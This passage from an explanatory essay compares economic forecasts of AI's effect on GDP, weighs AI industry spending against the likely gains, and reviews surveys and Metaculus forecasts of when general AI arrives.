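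In Wachter and Wachter's lowest scenario, GDP rises 5%, which is three to five times his estimate for GDP, and the rise comes a few years sooner. They describe this scenario as an order of magnitude above estimates like his, but they are comparing their rise in GDP with his 0.7% rise in productivity.

Much of the remaining gap comes from different assumptions. Acemoglu relies on early studies of how much AI saves on existing tasks, so he leaves out most of what better models or new kinds of work might add. Wachter and Wachter include all the sales the companies expect, even for work that nobody has yet shown AI can do. Acemoglu also thinks his own figure may be too high, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn, while harder tasks depend more on context and lack an objective measure of success. Monroe draws a similar distinction between testing a solar panel and arguing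 a jury case.

Acemoglu's estimate doesn't rule out economic criticality. If it is right, an AI industry of roughly today's size could pay for itself, but the planned expansion could not. In a $31.5 trillion economy, a gain of 1.1–1.6% is worth roughly $350–500 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic were spending at an annual rate of about $164 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which customers could cover with between a third and a half of the gain. Even the whole gain would not cover the $755 billion that the five large companies planned to invest in 2026 alone.

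### What forecasters were asked

Forecasters have mostly answered questions about what AI will be able to do. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, published in 2024, 2,778 AI researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined estimate was a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey one year before.

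This condition is much harder to meet than economic criticality. If machines could do every task more cheaply, Monroe's equilibrium for economic criticality would never arrive, because there would always be more work to take over. The forecast is therefore more informative about how far growth could continue than about when AI will start paying for itself.

Wachter and Wachter also report a median forecast of about 2028 for artificial general intelligence, as of March 2026, from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. By July, Metaculus showed August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system, so the 2028 date seems to fit the easier question better. Neither question requires the system to earn anything, so a laboratory could meet the criteria for either with a model that costs far more to run than customers would pay.

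Elon Musk said in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years, which means growth of 12–15% a year. That would be faster than the growth from two further jumps in the Wachters' model, but below Nordhaus's 20%. Musk runs companies that need investors to believe in rapid growth.

These forecasts concern different events, as do Christiano's 30% and Monroe's 90% for 2033, so averaging them would be meaningless. A forecast of economic criticality would need a question such as "In 2028, will final customers pay more for AI than the industry spends on chips, buildings, electricity, staff and research?"
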